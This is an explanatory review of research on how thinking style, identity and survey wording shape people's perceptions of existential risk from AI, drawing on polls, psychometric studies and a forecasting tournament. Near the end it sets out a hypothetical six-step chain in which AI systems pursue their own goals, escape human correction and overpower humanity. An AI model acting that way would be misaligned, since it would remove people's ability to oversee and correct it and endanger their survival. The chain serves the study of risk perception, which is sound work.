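# Cognitive style, identity and perceptions of existential risk from AI

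## What do studies mean by thinking style, identity and worry about AI?

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. The public is divided about it. In September 2026, 38% of American adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Specialists also disagree widely. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of concerned experts gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while a sceptical group, mostly people with a record of accurate short-run forecasts, gave 0.12%.

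People who disagree about existential risk from AI can read the same papers and try the same AI systems, so psychologists have looked for part of the explanation in the people themselves: how they habitually think, how AI affects their sense of their own or humanity's intelligence, and what they would like to be true. Most of this research is about attitudes to AI in general, such as whether people trust it or expect it to take jobs. Much less is about existential risk, and attitudes to the two can differ, since someone who dislikes chatbots may still find talk of extinction absurd. Researchers who do ask about extinction measure several different things under similar names.

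### Four ways of asking about the risk

Worry is how concerned a person feels. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an article for the data site Our World in Data, takes the 73% who answered "somewhat" or "very" to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. That is fair if "a risk" means any chance above zero, but the answers don't show how large a chance people had in mind. People can worry about a danger they consider unlikely, as many airline passengers do. The answers also don't show what threat respondents pictured. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Wording probably matters too. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly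 likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, both below Quinnipiac's 73% for all adults.

A probability estimate is how likely a person says the catastrophe is. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience of a public lecture at Harvard how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming companies go on developing AI largely unimpeded. People chose among seven bands, from under 5% to above 95%, and said separately how confident they were. The confidence question helps distinguish people who say 50% after long thought from those who say it to mean "no idea".

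The format of the question strongly affects these numbers. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and adjusted the answers to match the population. The mean was 26%, the median 15% and the most common answer about 1%. Roughly 13% of adults would have chosen exactly zero. Two months earlier, when Rethink Priorities offered words instead of numbers, an estimated 66% of adults called extinction "not at all likely". News in between could explain some of the gap, but the public's general worry about AI hardly changed over those weeks, so most of the gap probably comes from the answer options, which suggests that few people have a settled estimate.

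A plausibility rating is looser, in that people judge only whether the catastrophe, or some account of how it would come about, is believable. In YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human…* (2026), a daily question for the British public, respondents choose between "realistic" and "unrealistic". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) surveys how convincing AI experts find various "threat models", meaning accounts of how AI could do catastrophic damage. An expert can find every step of such an account believable and still give the whole a low probability, because all the steps have to happen. If each of five steps has a 60% chance, given the ones before, the chance of all five is about 8%.

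Many opinion polls measure something between a probability and a plausibility rating, with answers such as "likely" that people interpret for themselves. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that 53% of Americans think it somewhat or very likely that AI will "destroy humanity". The polls differ in sample, date and wording, and destroying humanity need not mean extinction, but a twofold difference is still large for what looks like the same question.

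Policy priority is how much a person thinks society should do about the risk, compared with other things it could do. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Survey researchers have used the sentence since, and Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with it. But people can agree with the statement without putting AI ahead of any other issue. When voters in Jain's study had to name their two top issues, only 6% named AI.

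The same person can score high on one of these measures and low on another. In Jain's poll, 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. According to the headline, these voters don't care, but some may think the danger is far off, that politicians can do nothing about it, or that the rent is more pressing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, so at least 13% of adults show the opposite combination, backing such standards without reporting concern about human survival.

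Similarly, before the Harvard talk, 93% of the 89 audience members who completed both surveys agreed that the risk should be a global priority, yet 43% put its probability below 40%. At least 36% therefore gave both answers. These answers are consistent, since a person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% has ample reason to want governments to act. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their level of concern doesn't indicate the public's.

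Worry about AI and estimates of its risk could have different psychological causes. An anxious temperament could raise worry without changing a person's probability estimate, while training in forecasting could change the estimate without affecting worry. When a study links a trait to "perceived AI risk", the meaning of that link therefore depends on which question people answered.

### Cognitive style and ability

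Cognitive style is a person's habitual way of thinking. *Cognitive Style Shaped by Framing* (Selart, 2026) distinguishes it from ability, which is how well a person performs. More ability helps on any task that calls for it, whereas a style that helps with one task can hinder another.

In practice, tests of thinking style overlap with tests of ability. Selart timed 72 students at a Scandinavian university as they searched for simple shapes inside complicated figures, an old test of style. The students also did matrix puzzles, a standard test of ability in which the solver works out the rule behind a pattern and finds the missing piece. Scores on the two correlated at 0.383, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Lacko, Prošek and colleagues (2023), in *Analytic and holistic cognitive style as a set of independent manifests*, describe a long-running complaint that the early style tests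 measured ability all along. They tried six instruments on 392 Czech participants and advised against several. Tests in which people judge a line regardless of the frame around it looked unreliable and overlapped with intelligence, and answers to the questionnaire did not fit the pattern its theory predicted. They also point out that what people say about their own style is often unrelated to how they perform on style tests. Two researchers who both write about "analytic thinkers" may therefore be describing quite different people.

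Research on what people believe relies mostly on other measures. One is cognitive reflection, the tendency to check and override a first, intuitive answer. Shane Frederick's 2005 Cognitive Reflection Test consists of problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. The intuitive answer is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the pair $1.10.

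Anyone who adds up the first answer that comes to mind will see that it is wrong, so researchers treat the score as a sign of how readily people stop to check. But someone who checks and cannot do the arithmetic gets no credit, so the test partly measures ability as well as thinking style.

Need for cognition is how much a person says they enjoy effortful thinking, including abstract thinking. It is measured by questionnaire, with statements such as "The notion of thinking abstractly is appealing to me". In *Four converging measures of temporal discounting*, respondents rated their agreement with 18 of these statements on a six-point scale. According to *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition*, John Cacioppo and Richard Petty wrote 45 statements and kept the 34 that best separated university teachers from assembly-line workers, and a shorter version followed. The scale therefore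 probably also reflects education and occupation, both of which could affect what a person thinks about AI.

Actively open-minded thinking is the willingness to look for evidence against one's own view and to revise that view. Studies also measure it with a questionnaire, in which people say, for instance, whether one should take account of evidence that contradicts one's beliefs. It differs from need for cognition because a person may love thinking but use it only to defend the view they started with. The measure's weakness is that people describe the standard they approve of, which they may not live up to.

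### Four meanings of "abstract reasoning"

Discussions of who worries about AI often mention "abstract reasoning", because the feared catastrophe lies in the future and much of the case for expecting it rests on argument. People use the phrase in at least four ways.

In studies of thinking style, abstract thinking can mean an ability, which matrix puzzles test, or the enjoyment of thinking abstractly, which an item on the need-for-cognition scale measures. The two often go together, but many people enjoy abstract puzzles without being good at them.

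Someone may also trust theoretical argument, meaning they accept a surprising conclusion because a chain of reasoning leads to it, without having seen an example. A mathematician can be very good at following such reasoning and still put little trust in an argument about the future of the world, because they know how often convincing proofs turn out to be flawed.

Lastly, construal level is psychologists' term for how abstractly or concretely a person pictures something at a given moment. For example, someone might picture a disaster as "a catastrophe for humanity" or as one particular hospital without power. Unlike ability, taste and trust, which are fairly lasting features of a person, construal level is a passing state that an experimenter can try to change by rewording a paragraph participants read.

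Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others. Even if people with high matrix scores worried more about AI, it would not follow that describing the danger abstractly makes people worry more, and it could well make them worry less.

### Motives and identity

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. People who do this hold unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard than welcome evidence, so their reasons feel honest to them. An engineer with savings in AI shares has a motive to conclude that the risk from AI is small, and a campaigner whose career depends on the danger has the opposite motive.

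Identity threat is the sense that something undermines a person's self-image or a group they belong to. A translator whose work a machine now does in seconds may feel a threat to their intellectual identity, the part of their self-image that rests on being clever, knowledgeable or expert. Other people may feel that AI threatens human identity, if they believe that certain abilities set humans apart from machines and animals. Some people may respond to the threat by belittling the machine and others by fearing it, so feeling threatened is not enough to predict a person's view of existential risk.

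### How to read the numbers

Most findings in this field are correlations. The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when people who score high on one measure tend to score high on the other, negative when they tend to score low on it, and zero when there is no such tendency along a straight line. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, the chance that a person above the median on a trait is also above the median on worry is

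½ + arcsin(*r*)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. At *r* = 0 this is 50%, a coin toss. At *r* = 0.2 it is about 56%, and at *r* = 0.3 about 60%. So among 100 people who score above the median on a trait that correlates with worry at 0.2, some 56 worry more than the median person and 44 worry less. A link of that size can matter across a population, but it is close to useless for guessing what any one person thinks. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in worry that goes along with the trait, which here is 4%.

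Errors of measurement usually pull a correlation towards zero. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from noise. The correlation a researcher can expect to see is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Take a true correlation of 0.3, a trait test with a reliability of 0.6 and a worry question with a reliability of 0.7:

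0.3 × √(0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 0.19.

The need-for-cognition scale had a reliability of 0.86 in *Four converging measures of temporal discounting*. Using that figure instead of 0.6 raises the expected result to 0.23. So if two traits are truly related to worry to the same degree, the one with the more reliable questionnaire will look more important. Some tests of thinking style are far less reliable. Lacko and colleagues cite internal consistency (a common estimate of reliability) as low as 0.24 for one task.

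Small samples can make a correlation look stronger or weaker than it is. With Selart's 72 students, a correlation of 0.383 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.56. Results also depend on how participants are recruited. Roser left out every poll that used a panel anyone can join, and mentions one such poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. The Pew Research Center got 3% from a panel it had recruited at random. Psychologists often work with students or online volunteers, and careless answers can create a false correlation as well as weaken a real one.

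To compare two groups, researchers often report *d*, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. At *d* = 0.5, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the lower-scoring group about 64% of the time. Rethink Priorities reported this kind of percentage when it compared worry about AI's effects on daily life in April and June 2023. It was 52%, close to the 50% that would mean no change.

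Neither *r* nor *d* shows that one thing causes another. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe, and presents their lack of familiarity as an influence on how they judge the risk. That may be right, but experts who are already concerned have more reason to read about safety, and a third factor, such as their colleagues, could produce both the reading and the concern. A correlation between need for cognition and worry could similarly arise if people who enjoy thinking come across more arguments about AI risk.

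Kestin and Soares provide somewhat stronger evidence because they asked the same people before and after a talk. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine gave a higher probability after the talk and none gave a lower one. But the study had no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker argue for a view may feel some pressure to agree. To isolate a cause, researchers have to assign people at random to different conditions and compare the results. They can do this with a talk or the wording of a paragraph, but not with a lifelong cognitive style, so the evidence on lasting traits is mostly correlational.

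## Are reflective and abstract thinkers more worried about AI?

Psychologists have studied both thinking style and views of AI, but they have rarely reported how the two are related, and hardly ever for existential risk. The question remains open, and there are decent reasons to expect a link in either direction.

### Why the link could go either way

Reflective people may worry more about AI because they tend to check their first reactions. Many people's first reaction to the idea of AI wiping out humanity is probably that it sounds like science fiction. A reflective person might still go through the unfamiliar argument step by step, find no obvious mistake and end up worried.

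Something similar seems to happen when people judge how bad extinction would be. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes research by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, who asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most of humanity and one that kills everyone. People with higher cognitive reflection scores were more likely to see a bigger difference between most people dying and everyone dying than between no catastrophe and most people dying. That answer is less intuitive because the second difference involves far more deaths. But a person can judge extinction this way and still think AI is harmless.

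The same habit of checking could instead make people distrust a vivid story, such as the old film plot of machines turning on their makers. Events that are easy to picture tend to feel likely, and reflection may counter that feeling. Research on misinformation gives this some support. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) cites evidence that people who share misinformation tend to score lower on reflection. *Thinking false and slow*, an analysis of 664 people, found that those who endorsed implausible claims did worse on the Cognitive Reflection Test. But they also took longer over the problems, and tempting wrong answers made up no larger a share of their mistakes than of other people's. They were apparently making an effort and still getting the answers wrong, which doesn't fit the usual picture of believers as hasty and intuitive.

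It is also unclear whether these findings apply to AI. Psychologists pick claims for such studies because they already consider them false or far-fetched. If reflective people reject bad claims, they will reject the claim that AI could end humanity only if it is also a bad claim, and the two sides disagree about whether it is.

Another possibility is that people who enjoy thinking use AI more, and like it more as a result. This would raise their trust in AI and perhaps lower their general fear of it. The effect on their worry about existential risk is unclear, because heavy users can be impressed by current AI and still be alarmed by what it may become.

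Each of these could be true of different people. Reflection might raise worry among people who have read the arguments and lower it among those who have only seen films about AI, so a survey that included both groups could find no link.

### Two studies that asked nearly the right questions

In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) developed a 13-item questionnaire on how critically people use AI, with statements such as "I try to check whether AI content is reliable". To see what the scale was related to, they gave other tests to 376 US adults from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. These included four reflection puzzles, 18 statements on need for cognition, 13 on actively open-minded thinking, and a five-item scale of attitudes to AI. The scale's three negative items cover fear of AI, job losses and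 the destruction of humankind.

These participants answered nearly all the relevant questions, but Lau and colleagues were testing their own scale of critical AI use, and they report how each measure relates to that scale, not how the measures relate to one another. Critical use of AI correlated at 0.36 with need for cognition and at 0.20 with actively open-minded thinking. It had no reliable link with the reflection puzzles (their regression result converts to a correlation of about −0.09). It correlated at 0.11 with negative attitudes to AI and at −0.13 with positive attitudes. In a further sample of 290 Americans who all used AI, these last two correlations changed sign, to −0.07 and 0.14, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

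It is tempting to join these up. People who enjoy thinking use AI more critically, and in the first sample critical users were slightly more negative about AI, so perhaps people who enjoy thinking are more negative about AI. The numbers don't support that step. If two measures correlate with a third at 0.36 and 0.11, their correlation with each other can lie anywhere in the range

0.36 × 0.11 ± √((1 − 0.36²)(1 − 0.11²)),

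which runs from −0.89 to 0.97. The only way to find out is to calculate the correlation from the data, which Lau and colleagues offer on request. With 376 people, a researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.14 between, say, reflection and the item on destroying humankind.

The German data are better for this purpose. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 adults in February 2025, using quotas for age, gender, region and education to make the sample resemble the German population. They were studying whether people would join a political discussion if AI did some of the moderating, but they also measured need for cognition with four statements, one of them about finding abstract thinking appealing. They also asked people how much they agreed, from 1 to 7, that "unchecked AI development could pose existential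 threats to humanity". The average answer was 4.91, the highest of the five risks listed. Losing control over our lives came next at 4.78, and job losses came last at 4.16.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch then used need for cognition and an index of all five risks as separate predictors of willingness to take part in a discussion. Each extra point on need for cognition went with 0.20 points more willingness on a seven-point scale, holding constant political engagement, attitudes to AI, and resources such as income and education. They do not report how need for cognition relates to the item on existential threats. Their data are online, however, and calculating that correlation looks like the easiest way to improve the evidence. With 1,850 people, the margin of error on a correlation near zero would be only about 0.05 either way.

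A correlation between need for cognition and perceived AI risk would need careful interpretation. People who agree that unchecked AI "could" pose a threat are rating its plausibility, not estimating its probability. Some people also tend to agree with any survey statement. Since all the statements on need for cognition and on AI risk are worded so that agreement counts as a high score, that habit alone would create a positive correlation. The survey also contains five statements about the benefits of AI, on the same scale. If need for cognition correlated equally with agreement about benefits and about risks, the likely explanation would be a habit of agreeing, or perhaps a general interest in AI, and not worry.

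### Trust in AI and fear of it

Where researchers do report the relation between thinking style and views of AI, they mostly asked about trust or acceptance.

Rahman, AlShakhsi and colleagues (2025), in *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI*, surveyed 316 people in the UK and 323 Arab participants. They measured acceptance (the personal and social benefits people saw in AI) separately from fear (ethical concerns and risks). People with a higher need for cognition tended to be more accepting of AI, in an analysis that also included the Big Five personality traits and people's sense of control over their own lives. The trait they link to greater fear is neuroticism. They say personality had less influence overall than they expected.

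This fits the idea that people who enjoy thinking use AI more and so like it more, but greater use can't explain much of the difference in liking. Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, found a correlation of 0.23 between using AI and a favourable attitude to it. In Lau and colleagues' second sample, critical use of AI correlated at 0.26 with how often people used it. If need for cognition were linked to use about as strongly, and use were its only connection to liking AI, need for cognition and liking AI would correlate at 0.26 × 0.23, or roughly 0.06. A poll would need more than 2,000 people to detect that reliably.

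*Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) tested whether analytic thinkers are harder to fool. Its 238 participants played an investment game and then read made-up predictions about their own future investing, presented as coming from an AI system, astrology and a personality test. The researchers combined reflection puzzles and need for cognition into a single score. Participants who scored one point higher rated the AI predictions as more valid, by an average of 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. The result narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold: if there were no real link, chance alone would produce one at least this strong 6.5% of the time (p = 0.065).

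If anything, the more analytic participants were slightly more taken in. The difference was small, with one standard deviation on the combined score corresponding to about 0.19 points. The same calculation gives 0.40 points for belief in the paranormal. Thinking style had almost no link with judgements of how reliable or useful the AI predictions were.

The study's statistical model makes the figure hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues held constant paranormal belief, gullibility, attitude to AI, the Big Five, familiarity with each source of predictions, interest in investing, age, gender and education. If thinking style affects trust partly by making people view AI more positively, then holding attitude to AI constant removes part of the effect they were looking for. The score also combines reflection with enjoyment of thinking, so it doesn't show which was responsible.

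There is even less evidence on fear. *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, a study of how readily people explain a robot's behaviour by its beliefs and intentions, found practically no correlation (−0.03) between need for cognition, or how much people enjoy thinking, and finding robots disturbing. Need for cognition did correlate with seeing robots as agents, at 0.45, which is large for this field. This may be relevant because much of the case for existential risk treats AI systems as agents that pursue goals. People who enjoy thinking may accept that premise more easily without being any more frightened. However, participants were judging present-day robots, not considering whether a future system might take over.

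### Surveys that do ask about extinction or loss of control

Surveys about extinction usually record people's demographics but not their cognitive style. In *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), Rethink Priorities asked people in the UK to name, without prompts, the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, then related the answers to demographic variables.

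Coelho and colleagues came closer to the subject by asking 159 Americans on Prolific about their fear of the "singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins improving itself. One of the survey's seven items was about AI becoming uncontrollable. They did not measure thinking style but did record education, which correlated with fear at −0.04. Education is a poor stand-in for reflection, and the sample is small enough that the true correlation could plausibly be anything from about −0.20 to 0.12. People without programming skills were a little more fearful, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

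Surveying readers of rationalist and effective altruist websites can distort the correlation between thinking style and worry about AI in several ways, because these readers chose to be there. The rationalist community tries to reason more accurately and grew up largely around the website LessWrong. Effective altruists look for the ways of doing good that help most. Both groups appeal to researchers because they have discussed AI risk for years and their members tend to tolerate long questionnaires.

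A survey of a website's readers could find a negative correlation between reflection and worry about AI even if the two were unrelated in the general public. This would happen if the site attracted people who either love careful reasoning or fear AI. Readers who weren't very reflective would have come because they feared AI, so the less reflective readers would be more worried. If the readers were exactly the tenth of the public with the highest combined score on the two traits, the correlation among them would be about −0.71. Real websites filter much less strictly, so the distortion would be smaller, but it could easily outweigh a true correlation of 0.1.

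Comparing readers with the general public creates the opposite illusion. The readers would score higher on both reflection and worry, so one would seem to lead to the other even if the website simply attracted people with both traits. A third problem is that if nearly all readers are highly reflective, their reflection scores vary too little to correlate strongly with anything. If reflection scores vary half as much among readers as in the public, a true correlation of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.1.

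The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed has the same weakness. Nate Soares, who gave the talk and co-authored the survey, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that advanced AI is extremely dangerous. People may have come because they enjoy ideas or because they were already afraid of AI. Even if the survey had included reflection puzzles, a correlation between puzzle scores and fear of AI would be weak evidence about people who did not attend.

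The table sorts the results by what the researchers asked about.

| Subject | Study and sample | Thinking measure | Result | Held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Existential risk:** unchecked AI could pose existential threats | Jungherr and Rauchfleisch; 1,850 adults, Germany | Need for cognition | Not reported; data online | n/a |
| **Existential risk, in part:** fear of the singularity | Coelho and colleagues; 159 adults, US | None (education only) | −0.04 | Nothing |
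| **General fear:** negative attitudes to AI | Lau and colleagues; 376 adults, US | Reflection, need for cognition, open-minded thinking | Not reported; data on request | n/a |
| **General fear:** finding robots disturbing | *The Intentional Stance Test-2* | Need for cognition | −0.03 | Nothing |
| **Trust and use:** acceptance of AI | Rahman and colleagues; 316 UK and 323 Arab participants | Need for cognition | Positive | Big Five, sense of control |
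| **Trust and use:** belief in made-up AI predictions | Lee and colleagues; 238 participants | Reflection and need for cognition combined | 0.13 points per point (p = 0.065) | Attitude to AI, personality, demographics and others |
| **Trust and use:** critical use of AI | Lau and colleagues; 376 adults, US | Reflection; need for cognition; open-minded thinking | About −0.09; 0.36; 0.20 | Nothing |

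None of these results is a correlation between a measure of thinking style and a view of existential risk, and none of the studies gave people a separate test of reasoning ability, such as matrix puzzles. Any claim that people worried about extinction are deeper or sloppier thinkers than others is therefore a guess. There is modest evidence that people who enjoy thinking are more accepting of AI, but accepting AI is a different attitude from being unworried about extinction.

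### A study that could answer the question

The study would not be difficult to run. Researchers would recruit adults at random from the general population, not from a website about AI or a pool of experienced survey-takers. They would ask how worried people are about AI causing human extinction and, separately, what percentage chance they give it of happening by a given date. They would measure cognitive reflection, need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking afterwards, so that a frustrating puzzle doesn't affect the answers about AI.

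Reflection is the hardest of the three to measure well. In Lau and colleagues' sample, 84% correctly said how many sheep a farmer has left when all but 8 of 15 have died, and such an easy puzzle hardly separates people. They cite research in which 40–50% or more of participants in online and student samples had seen reflection puzzles before, and evidence that scores mostly reflect general intelligence and numeracy. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* defends the scores because they predict performance on reasoning tasks even after allowing for intelligence, but it also calls for new items. A decisive study would use new reflection puzzles and add matrix puzzles and a short numeracy test, to check whether reflection predicts anything that ability doesn't.

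Numeracy also matters for the percentage question, because people who are comfortable with probabilities may give lower figures for any unlikely event and so look like AI sceptics. A survey could test this by asking for the chance of extinction from nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid as well. If reflective people gave lower figures for everything, the result would show how they use percentages rather than how worried they are about AI.

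Correlations in this field are often small, so the study should be able to detect one of 0.1. The number of people required is approximately

*n* = (2.80 / artanh *r*)² + 3.

Here artanh is a standard transformation that barely changes small correlations. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the usual 5% threshold, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the link if it exists (80% power). For *r* = 0.1, a study needs about 780 people. A correlation of exactly zero in a study of that size would still be informative, because it would rule out anything much beyond 0.07 in either direction.

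A sample of 780 is a minimum, because unreliable measures shrink the observed correlation. If the reflection test has a reliability of 0.6 and the worry question has a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.1 would show up as about 0.065, which takes nearly 1,900 people to detect.

Researchers would also want to ask how much people had read or heard about the arguments for AI risk, to see whether reflection has opposite effects on people who know the arguments and people who don't. If the correlation were 0.1 in one half of the sample and −0.1 in the other, they could detect the difference with about 790 people. If the correlations were 0.15 and 0.05, they would need about 3,100. That is a large sample for a psychology experiment, but Rethink Priorities has already asked more than 2,400 Americans a question about extinction. Adding a few thinking-style items would have made that survey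 longer but not much harder to run.

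## Do people who expect catastrophe put more trust in theoretical arguments?

The best evidence comes from a two-month debate about AI risk among 22 forecasters and AI specialists. The researchers who ran it thought that participants who expected catastrophe gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics wanted real examples. But the researchers did not measure trust in theory, and the worried participants may have relied on theory because little other evidence was available.

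### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Experts also gave higher figures than superforecasters for extinction from other causes, but the gap was much wider for AI. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

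Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worry, and others that the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them. To investigate, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to work out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it at length in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal Risk Analysis published an article on it in 2025, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

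### Eight weeks of argument

The collaboration took place in April and May 2023. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew about AI, and the institute expected them to put the chance above 10%. Several also had strong forecasting records. The search for concerned participants began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

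Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. This is narrower than most definitions of existential risk. It would not include AI taking control permanently but leaving billions of people alive in a working economy.

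The sceptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and then looked for "cruxes", near-term events that would change their estimates. Together with the researchers, they came up with about 250 cruxes and made forecasts on the 33 most promising. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

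The estimates changed very little. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, and those three would probably have noticed the reaction to it without taking part in the study.

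People in other adversarial collaborations don't often report a clear change of mind either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as "complicated". So the stalemate over AI doesn't show that people are unusually stubborn about this subject.

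### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap between the two groups. The first was that they did not understand each other. In a survey at the end, both groups listed the three best arguments on each side, and their accounts of the opposing case mostly matched what its supporters had written. Some participants still felt misunderstood, but misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of such a large gap.

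The second explanation, that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030, was partly true but accounted for little of their disagreement. Learning the answer to one of the best near-term questions would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The third was that they disagreed about the longer term, and here the researchers found more. The table gives the median answers.

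| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (final estimate) | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| A severe outcome from AI (extinction, half the population lost or very low well-being) by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
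| A severe outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The sceptics expected machines to outperform people at nearly all mental work within the century, and they gave almost the same probability as the concerned group to things going badly wrong within a thousand years. But they thought this would take far longer, and that killing nearly everyone would be hard even for a very capable AI.

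The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants tended to start from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a cleverer species, reached their continents. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned group was also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics considered a poor way to forecast.

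That last observation came from reading what participants wrote and listening to their calls. Nobody filled in a questionnaire about trust in theory or judged arguments on an unrelated subject. The two groups also differed in profession. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who usually begin with a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, whereas AI safety research consists partly of theoretical arguments about systems that don't exist yet. The contrast may therefore reflect the participants' professions rather than their expectations of catastrophe, and it is hard to tell which because only two of the sceptics were domain experts.

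Rosenberg and colleagues also speculate that the sceptics may be more conscientious, because they spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and answered emails readily. Some early reviewers suggested that the concerned participants might be more open to new experiences. Nobody tested either idea, and people with demanding jobs could miss deadlines for reasons unrelated to character.

### What several steps do to a probability

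Many of the sceptics thought of extinction as the end of a long chain of events. A simplified version might have six steps:

1. Companies build AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals of their own over long periods.
3. Those goals conflict with human survival.
4. People fail to notice or correct the problem in time.
5. The systems gain the means to overpower humanity.
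6. They use those means, and almost nobody survives.

If each step has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At 70% each, it is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Two people who both consider every step likely can therefore reach very different estimates of the overall chance.

The actual gap between the groups was much bigger than that. To reach 20% in six equal steps, a person has to give each step a probability of about 76%. To reach 0.12%, they have to give each step about 33%, or give five steps 70% and the sixth less than 1%. The sceptics must have thought that several of the steps were unlikely, or that one was close to impossible, because the number of steps alone can't explain their figure.

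A general distrust of theory isn't enough to explain the figure either. Suppose someone accepts that the chain, if correct, gives a 53% chance of catastrophe, but thinks there is only one chance in ten that it is correct. They should still put the risk at 5% or more. To get down to 0.12%, they would have to give the chain less than one chance in 400 of being correct. Few people are that sure an argument is wrong merely because it is theoretical, so the sceptics' specific objections, such as the difficulty of killing everyone, probably matter a great deal.

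Concerned participants can challenge the multiplication itself. One problem is that later steps depend on earlier ones. Someone who judges each of the six steps separately might give each 70% and multiply to get 12%. But if AI already has goals that conflict with human survival, it has more reason to seek the means to overpower people. If the first step has a 70% chance and each later one has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is

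0.7 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

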